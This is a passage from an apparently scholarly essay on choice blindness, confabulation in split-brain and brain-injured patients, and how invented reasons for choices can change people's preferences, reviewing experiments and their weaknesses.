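Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter switched three of them. Participants objected at the time on only 46 of the 354 switched trials, or 13%. Some said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something, but the total for all forms of detection was no more than 26%. People did better when they could look for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they caught no more than 27% of the switches as they happened. Johansson and colleagues think these figures are, if anything, too high, because a person who has caught one switch starts watching for the next.

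They named the effect choice blindness, but they could count only how often people failed to report a switch. The term is best used for failures to report, because researchers disagree about how often people also failed to notice the switch.

The great advantage over the stocking study is that the experimenter doesn't need to know what caused the choice. Suppose a participant picks a photo of a blonde woman, is handed the photo of a dark-haired woman instead, and says she chose it for the dark hair. Dark hair cannot be what drew her to the blonde. Sandis's defence of the stocking shoppers does not apply to her, because the dark hair belonged to the face she turned down, so she can only have made it her reason after choosing.

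The trick exposes only some answers as invented. A participant who says that the woman has nice eyes might mean the woman in the picture she is holding or the one she originally chose, and Johansson and colleagues classed some answers as too general to assign to either face. Other answers plainly described the original choice. For example, one participant holding a picture of a solemn woman explained the choice by saying that the woman had smiled. An unreported switch therefore does not always mean that the participant invented a reason.

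### Reasons for real and switched choices

Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a switch, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between the reasons people gave for real choices and for switched ones. People were also no more likely to be lost for words after a switch. They questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but only in 5% of their reports.

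Raters might miss subtle differences, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) collected new reports and analysed the wording in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. Eighty participants judged 15 pairs each and caught 27.5% of the switches. After removing the trials in which participants caught the switch and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 reports on real choices and 163 on switched ones. About half the reports were short, averaging 20 words. For the others, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions to keep people talking for up to a minute, which raised the average to 97 words.

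The researchers had expected huge differences. Someone explaining a choice she had not made might hedge and hesitate more, name fewer details or show less warmth. She might use simpler language because she was improvising, or say "I" less often, as liars tend to. So they measured hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, pronouns, word length, variety of vocabulary and verb tense. Only two of more than 30 measures differed, and only in the long reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about switched ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With so many tests, a few differences of this size are likely to occur by chance, and neither is statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

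The researchers then looked for the same two differences in their 2005 reports and did not find them. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had not encouraged people to keep talking in 2005, and the short reports from 2006 showed no difference either.

They also used latent semantic analysis, which places words close together if they tend to occur in the same contexts. They worked out these positions from a million words of Swedish text and represented each report by the average position of its words. They then tested whether reports on real and switched choices lay further apart than two randomly formed groups, and again found little difference between the two kinds of report. Both methods were sensitive enough to detect differences between men's and women's reports.

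If people explained real choices and switched choices by different processes, one might expect the explanations to differ somewhere. The Lund group therefore suggested that ordinary explanations may also contain a lot of confabulation, but called this a sweeping hypothesis that still needed testing.

The researchers' evidence that the two kinds of report have the same source is weak, because explanations from different sources can sound alike. A local who knows the way to the station and a stranger who is guessing may give directions in the same words. This is especially likely with faces, since people say the same few things about nearly every face. The researchers themselves cite work on lying in which untrained people could barely tell lies from truths by the words alone, and calibrated software was right only 60–65% of the time. If even deliberate lies are so hard to detect from wording,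 the failure to find a difference between the two kinds of report is poor evidence of a shared source.

It would be better to test whether the reasons people give predict their choices. If a participant says she chose a face for its smile, researchers could check whether she tends to choose smiling faces in other pairs. Morris and colleagues did something similar with choices of homes and found that people's ordinary reports contained a good deal of information about their choices. The Lund comparison does show that a fluent, detailed and confident explanation is no sign that the speaker knows the cause.

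### Jam and tea in a supermarket

Strangers' faces are hard to describe, and people may not care much which one they pick. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) therefore tried the method in a supermarket in Lund, posing as consultants checking the quality of the shop's products. They asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and switched either the jams or the teas for each shopper. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. While one experimenter talked to the shopper, the other turned the jars upside down. The shopper then sampled her supposed favourite again and explained why she preferred it.

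Shoppers objected on the spot in about 14% of switched trials, and in another 6 or 7% they said afterwards that they had noticed. In about 12% more, they said only that the sample seemed different this time, perhaps stronger or sweeter. Hall and colleagues generously counted these as detections too, bringing the total to about a third. Even when choosing between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and one that smelled of the aniseed drink Pernod, shoppers caught at most a fifth of the switches at once and fewer than half in all. They nonetheless rated the samples as easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea.

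Half of the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose, which should have made them more careful. It made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers who expected a gift reported fewer switches (20%, against 46% for the others). People may be reluctant to complain about a present, so some shoppers who said nothing may still have noticed the switch. Hall and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it more likely that some of the shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed when they hadn't.

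The study shows that choice blindness extends well beyond photographs. It adds less to the evidence on confabulation, because Hall and colleagues counted how many switches shoppers noticed but did not analyse the reasons shoppers gave.

### Noticing without saying so

In a commentary on the 2006 study, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that some participants suspect a mismatch but don't want to admit it to the experimenter. They also thought the choices were too trivial, because a person who hardly cares which face she picked may find it easier to invent a reason than to accept that her action went wrong. They proposed trying the method on moral decisions, as the Lund group later did.

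If Moore and Haggard are right that some participants noticed the swap but said nothing, the reported rate of blindness is too high. More seriously, some of the explanations may not be confabulation, which is sincere by definition. A participant who knows she is holding the wrong picture and makes up a reason to be polite is not confabulating.

The Lund group replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then seemed genuinely astonished to learn about the switches. In the 2005 experiment, they had also asked participants who reported no switch whether they would have noticed one, and 84% said they would. It would be odd for someone who had just noticed three switches to answer this question without mentioning them. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews had confirmed that participants were not just afraid to speak up. This is reasonable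 evidence that many people missed the switches, but it does not show how many others noticed and kept quiet.

Hall and colleagues gave three further reasons to think that supermarket shoppers who reported no switch had not noticed one. First, nobody should feel embarrassed to say that a second spoonful of jam tastes different. Second, the experimenters asked again after revealing the switches, when shoppers would be tempted to overstate what they had noticed rather than understate it. Third, shoppers were as confident after an unreported switch as after an ordinary trial. This last argument is the weakest, because someone who hides her suspicion in conversation can also hide it in a confidence rating.

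In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert guided the participant through describing how she had chosen. They report that participants detected the switch in 80% of these cases, compared with, by their count, about 20% in the original experiment. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of the process through specific mental acts.

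The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second. To catch a switch, a participant only has to remember which face she picked. A guided conversation may strengthen that memory, or make it easier to voice a doubt, without revealing why she picked the face. To show that guidance gives people access to their reasons, researchers would have to compare the guided accounts with the same people's later choices.

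### Pupil size and later recognition

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test of covert detection, which is noticing a switch without reporting it. The researchers ran the task on a computer, without sleight of hand. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in another, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. In eight of 30 trials, the computer displayed the rejected picture for five seconds while an eye tracker measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. The participant then explained the choice. At the end, the researchers told participants that some pictures had been switched and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

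| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Switches picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Switches neither reported nor picked out | 7% | 26% |
| Share of unreported switches picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a switch when explaining their choices, yet they later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight switches. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. One person was audibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures and then explained why they were the better choice. In both experiments, pupils were wider after switches than on ordinary trials, whether or not the person said anything.

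Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of covert detection, and their case is strong for the photographs. One weakness is that the recognition test came after the researchers had revealed the switches. A participant who remembered choosing the beach but explaining the forest could have realized only then that someone had tricked her. But before revealing anything, the researchers had asked whether people had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures.

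The evidence from faces, which are closer to the original experiment, is less clear. Only 11 of 20 people mentioned the switches before the researchers revealed them. Participants later picked out 20 of the 68 switches they had not reported. They also wrongly picked out about 9% of the ordinary pairs, so perhaps six of those 20 were lucky guesses. But they picked out only 53% of the switches they *had* reported, so the test probably misses many that people noticed and then forgot. Grassi and colleagues estimate people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported switches, but this figure combines both experiments and depends mostly on the photographs.

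Remembering the original choice also doesn't mean that someone noticed the switch. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports a study in which 88 people rated faces on a ten-point scale, then saw three of their ratings, each changed by three points. They detected 40.5% of the changes. They later gave their exact original rating for 43% of the faces where they had missed the change and 52% where they had caught it, a difference that could be due to chance. So a person may accept a false answer while still knowing her own, perhaps because she never compares the two. Some participants may also have noticed a change without saying so. The researchers asked about this, but discarded the answers because the questionnaire confused so many participants.

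The pupil measurements do not settle the matter, because pupils also widen with mental effort and might react to a mismatch of which the person is unaware. In the face experiment, they widened even after switches that people neither reported nor picked out later. The photograph experiment had only 16 usable trials of this kind, too few to draw any conclusion. Pupil size also predicted which switches people would report no better than chance. Grassi and colleagues discuss a 2023 study in which the Lund group also found wider pupils after unreported switches, although in that study the response to reported ones was larger. The Lund researchers suggested that the widening reflected effort and that participants were unaware of the switch. Grassi and colleagues consider this unlikely because so many of their own participants remembered the switches, but that argument relies on memory, and the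 pupil data fit either explanation.

It is also unclear how far results from a computer apply to a card trick. Participants at a computer can assume they pressed the wrong key, as many of these participants did. Someone who has just picked up what looks like the card she pointed to can't explain the mismatch that way, and may trust the card over her memory. But she would also have to accuse a person rather than a machine, which could make her more reluctant to speak up. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to such experiments, though they see no reason why covert detection should occur only at computers.

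### Rejecting the face one wanted

Moore later joined the Lund group for an experiment in which politeness is a less plausible explanation. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023) had 80 people choose between faces on a screen by dragging a cursor to one of them. After seeing the face they had supposedly chosen, participants selected the feature that had mattered most to them, or pressed a button that read "I actually prefer the other face". They could therefore reject a face without accusing anyone of switching it, yet they accepted 77% of switched faces. Some may still have noticed a switch without reporting it, since anyone who liked the new face well enough had no reason to press the button.

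In another condition, the researchers made the cursor veer to the wrong side but then displayed the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face in 59% of these trials. This is harder to attribute to politeness, because a person who remembered her choice and was only being polite would have been happy to keep the face. Participants seem to have inferred what they wanted from where the cursor went. Some may have pressed the button to protest about the cursor, but they also said they were very confident that they preferred the other face.

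Vogel and colleagues add that, in earlier studies, people eager to make a good impression were no more prone to choice blindness than others. Grassi and colleagues describe the results of such studies as mixed.

### What survives if many people noticed

In the original card experiment, participants did not comment on 308 of the 354 switches. If they had noticed 65.5% of these, as in the combined Tübingen figure, they would still have missed about 106. At the 29% rate for faces, they would have missed about 217. Neither rate necessarily applies to a card trick, but participants would have to have secretly noticed nearly every switch to account for the whole effect, and the participants' surprise and the rejected faces in the cursor experiment are both evidence against that. So it is still reasonable to conclude that healthy people sometimes sincerely explain a choice by something that cannot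 have produced it.

Some of their explanations may be more accurate than they look. A participant who sees the rejected face again may come to like it. If she then says the woman has lovely dark hair, she may be correctly describing what she likes now. She is confabulating only if she means that the hair was why she chose the face. The experimenter asked about the earlier choice, but people answered in a mixture of past and present tense, so it is not always clear whether they were explaining that choice or describing what they liked now.

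We cannot infer how common confabulation is from unreported switches, even within the experiment, because some people who did not report a switch were playing along and others were describing the face they first chose. Unreported switches are an even worse guide to how often people invent reasons for choices nobody has tampered with.

The comparison of reports depends less on whether people noticed the switch, because their explanations of switched choices sounded like their explanations of real ones either way. This means either that confabulated reasons can sound like ordinary ones or, if people did notice, that they can give equally convincing reasons for a choice they know they did not make. Researchers could measure how often each happens by switching only one card per person and asking, right after the explanation and before revealing anything, whether it was the card that person had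 picked.

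## How confabulation arises in brain injury and split-brain patients

The Lund participants sometimes explained choices they had not made, but the experiments could not show how they arrived at their explanations or why they accepted them. To confabulate, a person has to come up with an account and then fail to reject it, steps that Hirstein calls the creation phase and the checking phase in *Brain Fiction*. He argues that clinical confabulation usually requires two faults. One deprives the patient of some kind of knowledge, such as whether her arm is moving, and the other stops her from noticing that her account is wrong. Split-brain patients mainly provide evidence about how people produce accounts, and patients with memory disorders about how people check them.

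### A chicken claw and a snow scene

The corpus callosum is a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives what the person sees on the opposite side and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. After this surgery, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, so the patient usually cannot say what it was.

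In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux asked a split-brain patient known as P.S. about a choice whose cause he could not put into words. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the test. The experimenters showed a picture of a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a picture of a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to cards that matched what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, to match the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, to match the snow. When asked why, he said it was simple and explained both choices. The claw belonged with the chicken, and the shovel was for cleaning out the shed where chickens live.

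As in the face experiment, the researchers knew that the explanation was wrong. But P.S. really had chosen the shovel, and the researchers had not switched it for something else. His choice also had a sensible cause, so his situation was more like that of the director who hired Tim. His answer carried no information about that cause. If his right hemisphere had seen a coal heap and his left hand had again chosen the shovel, he would presumably still have talked about the chicken shed.

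Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an interpreter, a process that explains the person's own behaviour using whatever information reaches it. On this hypothesis, everyone has an interpreter, and surgery exposes it by cutting off some of its information. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a test in which Gazzaniga and Smylie found further evidence. They showed patients pictures of a saucepan and then water, to one hemisphere at a time. Patients could infer "boiling water" when the pictures went to the left hemisphere, but not the right.

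### What the interpreter hypothesis rests on

The split-brain patient P.S. had more language in his right hemisphere than any other such patient known at the time. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports that he had severe convulsions at about age two, which started in the left temporal region. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but P.S. could answer questions put to it by arranging Scrabble letters. When asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he often said aloud that he would be a draftsman. LeDoux and his co-authors warned that such a case shows what is possible, which may not be typical.

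It is also hard to show that the interpreter is on the left. Only the left hemisphere can answer aloud, so a spoken "why" question can't reveal whether the right hemisphere would invent explanations too. P.S. offered a rare chance to test this, because an experimenter could have asked his right hemisphere to spell out why his other hand had chosen the chicken. The saucepan test suggests that the hemispheres differ in drawing inferences as well as in speech, but it tested inferences about water, not explanations of the patient's own behaviour.

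A lack of information does not always lead to a made-up explanation. In *A little history goes a long way*, LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) compare split-brain patients with people who have blindsight, in whom damage to the visual cortex causes apparent blindness in part of the visual field. Both can respond appropriately to things they deny seeing. But people with blindsight typically say that they are guessing, even though they have a left hemisphere and can speak. A theory of the interpreter needs to specify when people invent a reason and when they admit that they have none. To establish this, researchers would have to count how often each patient does either, rather than rely on a few memorable answers.

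Few patients are available for such a count. According to UC Santa Barbara, surgeons now rarely perform the operation. Myers (1984) notes the common worries that split-brain patients differ from each other and that years of epilepsy may have changed their brains.

### How divided the patients are

The shovel test works only if the left hemisphere has no information about the snow. Researchers have long debated how completely the operation separates the hemispheres, and several from different sides of the debate wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that patients have great difficulty comparing the shapes of objects on opposite sides of the visual field. But patients can accurately report, with either hand or in words, that something appeared anywhere in the visual field and where it was. Patients who told early experimenters that they saw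 "nothing" may therefore have meant that they couldn't identify it.

De Haan and colleagues discuss three ways information could pass between the hemispheres. Surgeons leave connections deeper in the brain intact, each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and patients may learn to cue themselves, for example with a slight eye movement that signals to the other hemisphere where something appeared. The hemispheres can also combine their work on paper. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. He had drawn one word after the other on the same sheet, without combining them in his brain. When the researchers tried "sky" and "scraper", he did not draw a tall building.

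Tests of new patients have since provided evidence that complete surgery does divide people as the traditional account holds. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other. In another, patients had to name objects held in the left hand.

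| Correct answers | BT (partly cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Touch, other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming objects in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT passed every test, although Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass only the visual ones, because the remaining part of his corpus callosum usually carries visual information. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander and colleagues found from brain scans that activity in the two hemispheres also remained widely coordinated in patients with such remnants. BT had about six years to adapt, whereas some earlier patients with a similar remnant showed deficits within months of surgery, so the brain may need time to reroute information.

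The touch results are clear, at least for TJ, but the naming results are less clear. BT named four of five objects, which the researchers count as normal, while NR named three, which they count as a sign of disconnection. They also stopped some tests early to spare patients frustration.

The older evidence is harder to interpret because a centimetre of remaining corpus callosum can apparently make a patient look undivided, and P.S. had his operation in 1976, before surgeons could use MRI to check for remaining fibres. However, he could not name words that LeDoux and his co-authors flashed to his right hemisphere in their 1977 study, so he probably could not name the snow scene either. His left hemisphere might still have received a vaguer impression of the scene, but nothing in his answer suggests that it did.

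TJ also provided a possible new example of the interpreter. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks using her right hand, she could not even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns easily with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that her left hemisphere was rationalising its failure, though they admit that this is an anecdote. It is weak evidence because the left hemisphere is often poor at spatial tasks, and a person who cannot make sense of a pattern might reasonably say that something is wrong with her vision.

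### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

P.S. gave a false account because the information he needed did not reach the part of his brain that could speak. Nothing he knew contradicted the story about the chicken shed, so he might not have caught the error even if he had checked carefully. Some patients with memory disorders, by contrast, hold on to false ideas even when surrounded by evidence against them.

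*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery burst in her brain. She believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. No question had prompted these beliefs, which mostly came from old habits. The women acted on them and made up stories to justify what they did.

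Other patients confabulate only when someone asks them something. Clinicians have distinguished the two kinds since Bonhoeffer did so in 1901, and the usual terms, "spontaneous" and "provoked", come from Kopelman, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. Schnider divides them further. Provoked confabulations include wrong items that patients add in memory tests and false statements in conversation, the latter of which he calls momentary confabulations. He divides spontaneous confabulations into those that patients act on and rare, fantastic stories that make no sense. These forms can occur independently. For example, only a fairly small proportion of patients who confabulate in conversation have the confusion about reality that affected the psychiatrist.

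Healthy people's invented reasons are much closer to provoked confabulation. In the stocking study and the face experiment, people gave reasons because an experimenter asked for them, and they did not then act as though they were somewhere else. We may therefore learn little about healthy people from patients like the psychiatrist.

### Why a false idea goes unrejected

On the two-factor account, a faulty memory or percept first supplies a false idea, and a second fault stops the person from rejecting it. The main reason to assume a second fault is that many people with the first one do not confabulate. For example, many patients with severe amnesia just say they can't remember. Schnider compared such patients with others who acted on false beliefs. Memory was equally bad in both groups, so poor memory alone cannot explain the difference.

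He believes that the second group lack what he calls reality filtering, a process that signals when a thought does not relate to the present. To test it, he shows people a long series of pictures and asks them to point out any that they have already seen in that series. In this first run, they can safely say yes to any picture that seems familiar. He then repeats the task with the same pictures. All of them are now familiar, so people must sense whether they saw a picture earlier in this run or only in the previous one. Healthy people do this with little effort after a one-minute break. Patients who confuse reality wrongly say yes more and more often, even when the break lasts 30 to 60 minutes. As individual patients improved on the task, they also stopped confabulating and knew where they were again.

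The filter seems to work before a person has time to think. In healthy people, the brain's electrical response to pictures that were new to the second run differed from its response to the others after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Responses linked to recognition came later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. The patients' damage centred on the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, or on areas connected to it. In monkeys, damage to the same region makes it hard to give up a choice that no longer brings a reward. Schnider suggests that people use this old mechanism to discard expectations that fail to come true, such as the expectation of finding patients in the next room.

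Moscovitch, Gilboa and others favour the view that confabulation occurs when strategic retrieval goes wrong. Strategic retrieval is the deliberate search that remembering often involves, followed by a check that what came to mind fits the question and everything else the person knows. Gilboa and colleagues described confabulating patients who failed Schnider's task but also could not tell very similar items apart, which suggests a broader problem with checking the content of memories. Schnider replies that the two tasks produce opposite electrical signals in healthy brains, and that his patients did no worse than other amnesics on tests of planning and control. He accepts that both kinds of fault may contribute in some patients.

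The two accounts partly explain different things. Reality filtering better explains why someone leaves a therapy session to see imaginary patients, although most of the supporting experiments come from Schnider's own group, and only a minority of people with the typical damage develop the condition. Strategic retrieval seems more relevant to false answers in conversation, because answering a question requires searching for something to say and judging whether it is adequate. Neither account directly covers the false reasons people give for their choices. The director, for example, knows what day it is and whom she hired, and searching her memory would not have revealed the bias.

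### Denial of paralysis and blindness

People with anosognosia are unaware of a serious impairment or deny it. Some insist that they can move a paralysed arm, while people with Anton's syndrome claim to see although they are blind. The denial often leads to false explanations. Bortolotti's *Confabulatory explanations* gives the example of a woman with a paralysed leg who says that arthritis stops her from climbing stairs. This fits the two-factor account, since she lacks normal information about her leg and also does not conclude that it is paralysed when she repeatedly fails to move it.

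*The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* presents a theory that links such cases to the interpreter. After damage to the right hemisphere, information about the left side of the body may no longer reach the interpreter, which continues to produce accounts as if nothing had happened. Ramachandran has proposed that the explanations may instead be a defence against an unbearable truth. But a paralysed right arm should be just as hard to accept as a paralysed left one, and neurologists see this denial mainly after damage to the right hemisphere, which paralyses the left side. This difference favours the missing-information theory, though not decisively, because damage to the left hemisphere often impairs speech, which could hide a patient's denial.

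Like participants in choice blindness studies, some patients may know more than they say. Bortolotti mentions people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them but may be friendly towards the impostor. If a patient who denies her paralysis knows about it at some level, her arthritis story is closer to self-deception.

### Whether patients' confabulations flatter them

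Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues found that confabulations tend to have positive content. They proposed that patients' motives favour pleasant memories, which would make confabulation partly a way of improving one's situation. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* also cites Alkathiri and colleagues, who found a positive bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised.

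Confabulations can have a positive bias without any motive. A patient in hospital has lost her health, her work and much of her independence, so almost any memory that she mistakes for the present will be an improvement. Suppose that 70% of her memories of working life are pleasant, but only 10% of her days in hospital are. If her brain mixed up past and present at random, about 70% of her confabulations would be pleasant, and she would seem to be flattering herself. To show that motives matter, researchers have to compare her confabulations with her true memories from the same period, and also examine confabulations that portray her badly. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* notes that patients produce unpleasant confabulations too.

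That article also criticises the related idea that patients confabulate to fill embarrassing gaps. When asked what they did on 13 March 1985, patients say they don't know, just as other people do. They seem to confabulate when a plausible answer comes to mind, as one would expect if they accepted ideas they should have rejected.

Wishes could influence what patients say without flattery being the purpose of confabulation. Healthy people also have pleasant thoughts about being needed at work, but they recognise them as daydreams. A patient who can no longer tell the difference will act on some of these thoughts. Schnider allows that motives may shape the content of false ideas, although he found no link between gap-filling and the kind of confabulation on which patients act. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* found that pleasantness did not affect the filter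 itself. Recovery is further evidence against such a purpose, because patients stop confabulating when their filtering improves, even though many presumably still have plenty to be unhappy about. Weak filtering is therefore the better explanation, with wishes as one source of the ideas that get through.

### Do healthy people confabulate in the same way?

Hirstein thinks patients show that everyone constantly produces ideas about themselves and the world and has to check them. The shovel test supports his claim that everyone produces such ideas. P.S. explained his choice by a general belief about what shovels are for, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students explained "Tide" by the brand's fame. He did so even though his surgeons had not removed any of his frontal lobes.

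Healthy people can give explanations very like those of patients when hypnosis hides the real cause from them. Bortolotti's *Confabulatory explanations* describes an experiment in which Rahmanovic, Barnier and Cox suggested to highly hypnotisable people that one of their arms belonged to someone else, and told them to forget the suggestion. The participants then had to pick up objects next to the "foreign" arm. Those who reached across with the other arm explained that the nearer one was tired or felt heavy. However, people who respond strongly to hypnosis may also be unusually willing to play along.

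The case for shared checking is much weaker, because patients and healthy people react differently to correction. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients as feeling strongly that they are right and resisting the truth when confronted with it. The Lund participants were often astonished to learn that the photographs had been switched, but they accepted it. Even the clinical forms of confabulation can occur separately, so a single fault is unlikely to cause all of them and the healthy form as well.

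It seems most likely that healthy people and patients produce accounts in similar ways, but that healthy people's checks work and find nothing to reject. The director's answer was consistent with everything she knew about why she had hired Tim, even if she judged Arya's CV unfairly. Drugs that affect dopamine could help to test this. Schnider found that healthy people made more false-positive errors on a difficult version of his picture task after taking L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. Researchers could give both drugs to people in a choice-blindness experiment. If L-DOPA increased errors with the pictures but did not lead people to explain more of the switched choices, the faulty filter in patients would have little to do with the reasons healthy people invent.

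## How an invented reason can change what a person believes and wants

The director will probably never learn that she didn't hire Tim for his experience. After saying that she did, she may give experience more weight the next time she hires, or start to think of Tim as the experienced one in the office. Her explanation would then have created an attitude that she thought she was only describing. This could happen because she believes she preferred Tim on his merits, or because she made the case for him out loud. Most experiments don't separate these two causes, but a few allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

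### Discomfort or inference

In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts, a state he called cognitive dissonance, and change one of the thoughts to relieve the discomfort. A student who opposes higher tuition fees but has just written an essay supporting them can feel better by deciding that higher fees would not be so bad. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from 1967, explains the same change without assuming any discomfort. As Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) summarise it in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people infer their preferences from their own behaviour when their inner cues are ambiguous. The student notices that she argued for higher fees and concludes that she must be partly in favour. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, she relies on evidence that an observer could also use.

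Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) note in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that the two theories make almost identical predictions. Both predict that attitudes will change more when people act freely than when they act under orders. An order gives the student an excuse, which eases her discomfort, and makes her essay poor evidence of what she thinks.

The theories make different predictions when discomfort is absent or has another explanation. If the student thinks a pill has made her tense, dissonance theory predicts that she will change her mind less, while self-perception theory predicts no difference. Someone who has not noticed any inconsistency should have no discomfort to relieve, but she can still draw conclusions from what she thinks she did. Self-perception theory also predicts the largest changes in people whose feelings were already vague.

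### The free-choice artefact

Much of the classic evidence came from the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they typically rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower, and researchers took this wider gap to be an effect of choosing. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result can appear even when nobody's preferences have changed.

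Suppose a woman gives two paintings a 5. Ratings are imprecise, and her true liking is 5.5 for the first painting and 4.5 for the second, so she has rated one half a point too low and the other half a point too high. When she has to choose, she takes the first painting, because she does like it better. If she then rates both again, her errors are as likely to go one way as the other, so on average she will give them 5.5 and 4.5. The chosen painting has gained half a point and the rejected one has lost half a point:

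spread = (5.5 − 5) + (5 − 4.5) = 1.

A researcher who saw only the ratings would conclude that choosing had moved the paintings a full point apart. Even if the woman picked the painting she liked more only 80% of the time, the average spread would still be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. It would disappear only if her choice had nothing to do with what she liked.

Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate paintings twice before choosing between two they had at first rated about equally. The same spread appeared, even though the choice could not have influenced ratings they had already given. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) explains a further bias in Brehm's original study. Brehm dropped the 21% of participants whose choice contradicted their first ratings. These people may have had only a weak preference for the item they chose, and the comparison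 group, who made no choice, still included such people.

Researchers can allow for the artefact by comparing the usual order with Chen and Risen's, or avoid it by controlling which item a person believes she chose. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a meta-analysis of studies that did so, concludes that choosing has an effect of its own. The effect seems modest, since Johansson and colleagues cite an average of 0.26 standard deviations from four such studies. It may also be absent from some kinds of decision. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment that found no effect on decisions under risk. Perhaps people can judge a gamble by its odds and payoffs, which leaves them less to infer from having picked it.

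### Choosing without seeing the options

Researchers can control the choice by having people make it before they can see the options. Nakamura and Kawabata had 20 people rate 240 computer-generated faces from 1 to 8. They then told the participants that two faces would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred by intuition. In fact, the screen flashed two copies of an unrelated face. Two faces that the participant had rated equally then appeared, with a frame around the one she had supposedly picked. When people rated all the faces again, they liked the "chosen" ones more than before and the others no more or less.

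The frame alone does not explain this, because ratings of the chosen faces did not rise when people had to pick the face they liked less, or the rounder one. In an earlier experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which used holiday destinations, ratings rose only if people believed that they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. Nobody in these experiments had to give a reason, so believing that one has expressed a preference seems to be enough to create a small preference.

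Before the second round of ratings, Nakamura and Kawabata also told 22 people that their choices had been random. These people still liked the chosen faces more than before. If they had been inferring a preference from their choice, or easing their discomfort about it, learning that they had made no real choice should have undone the change. Perhaps they formed the preference at the moment of choosing and kept it after learning that the choice was random. But the difference between chosen and unchosen faces was no longer statistically significant, and the experiment had no uninformed group for comparison, so we can't tell whether informing people weakened the effect.

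### Arguing for higher tuition fees

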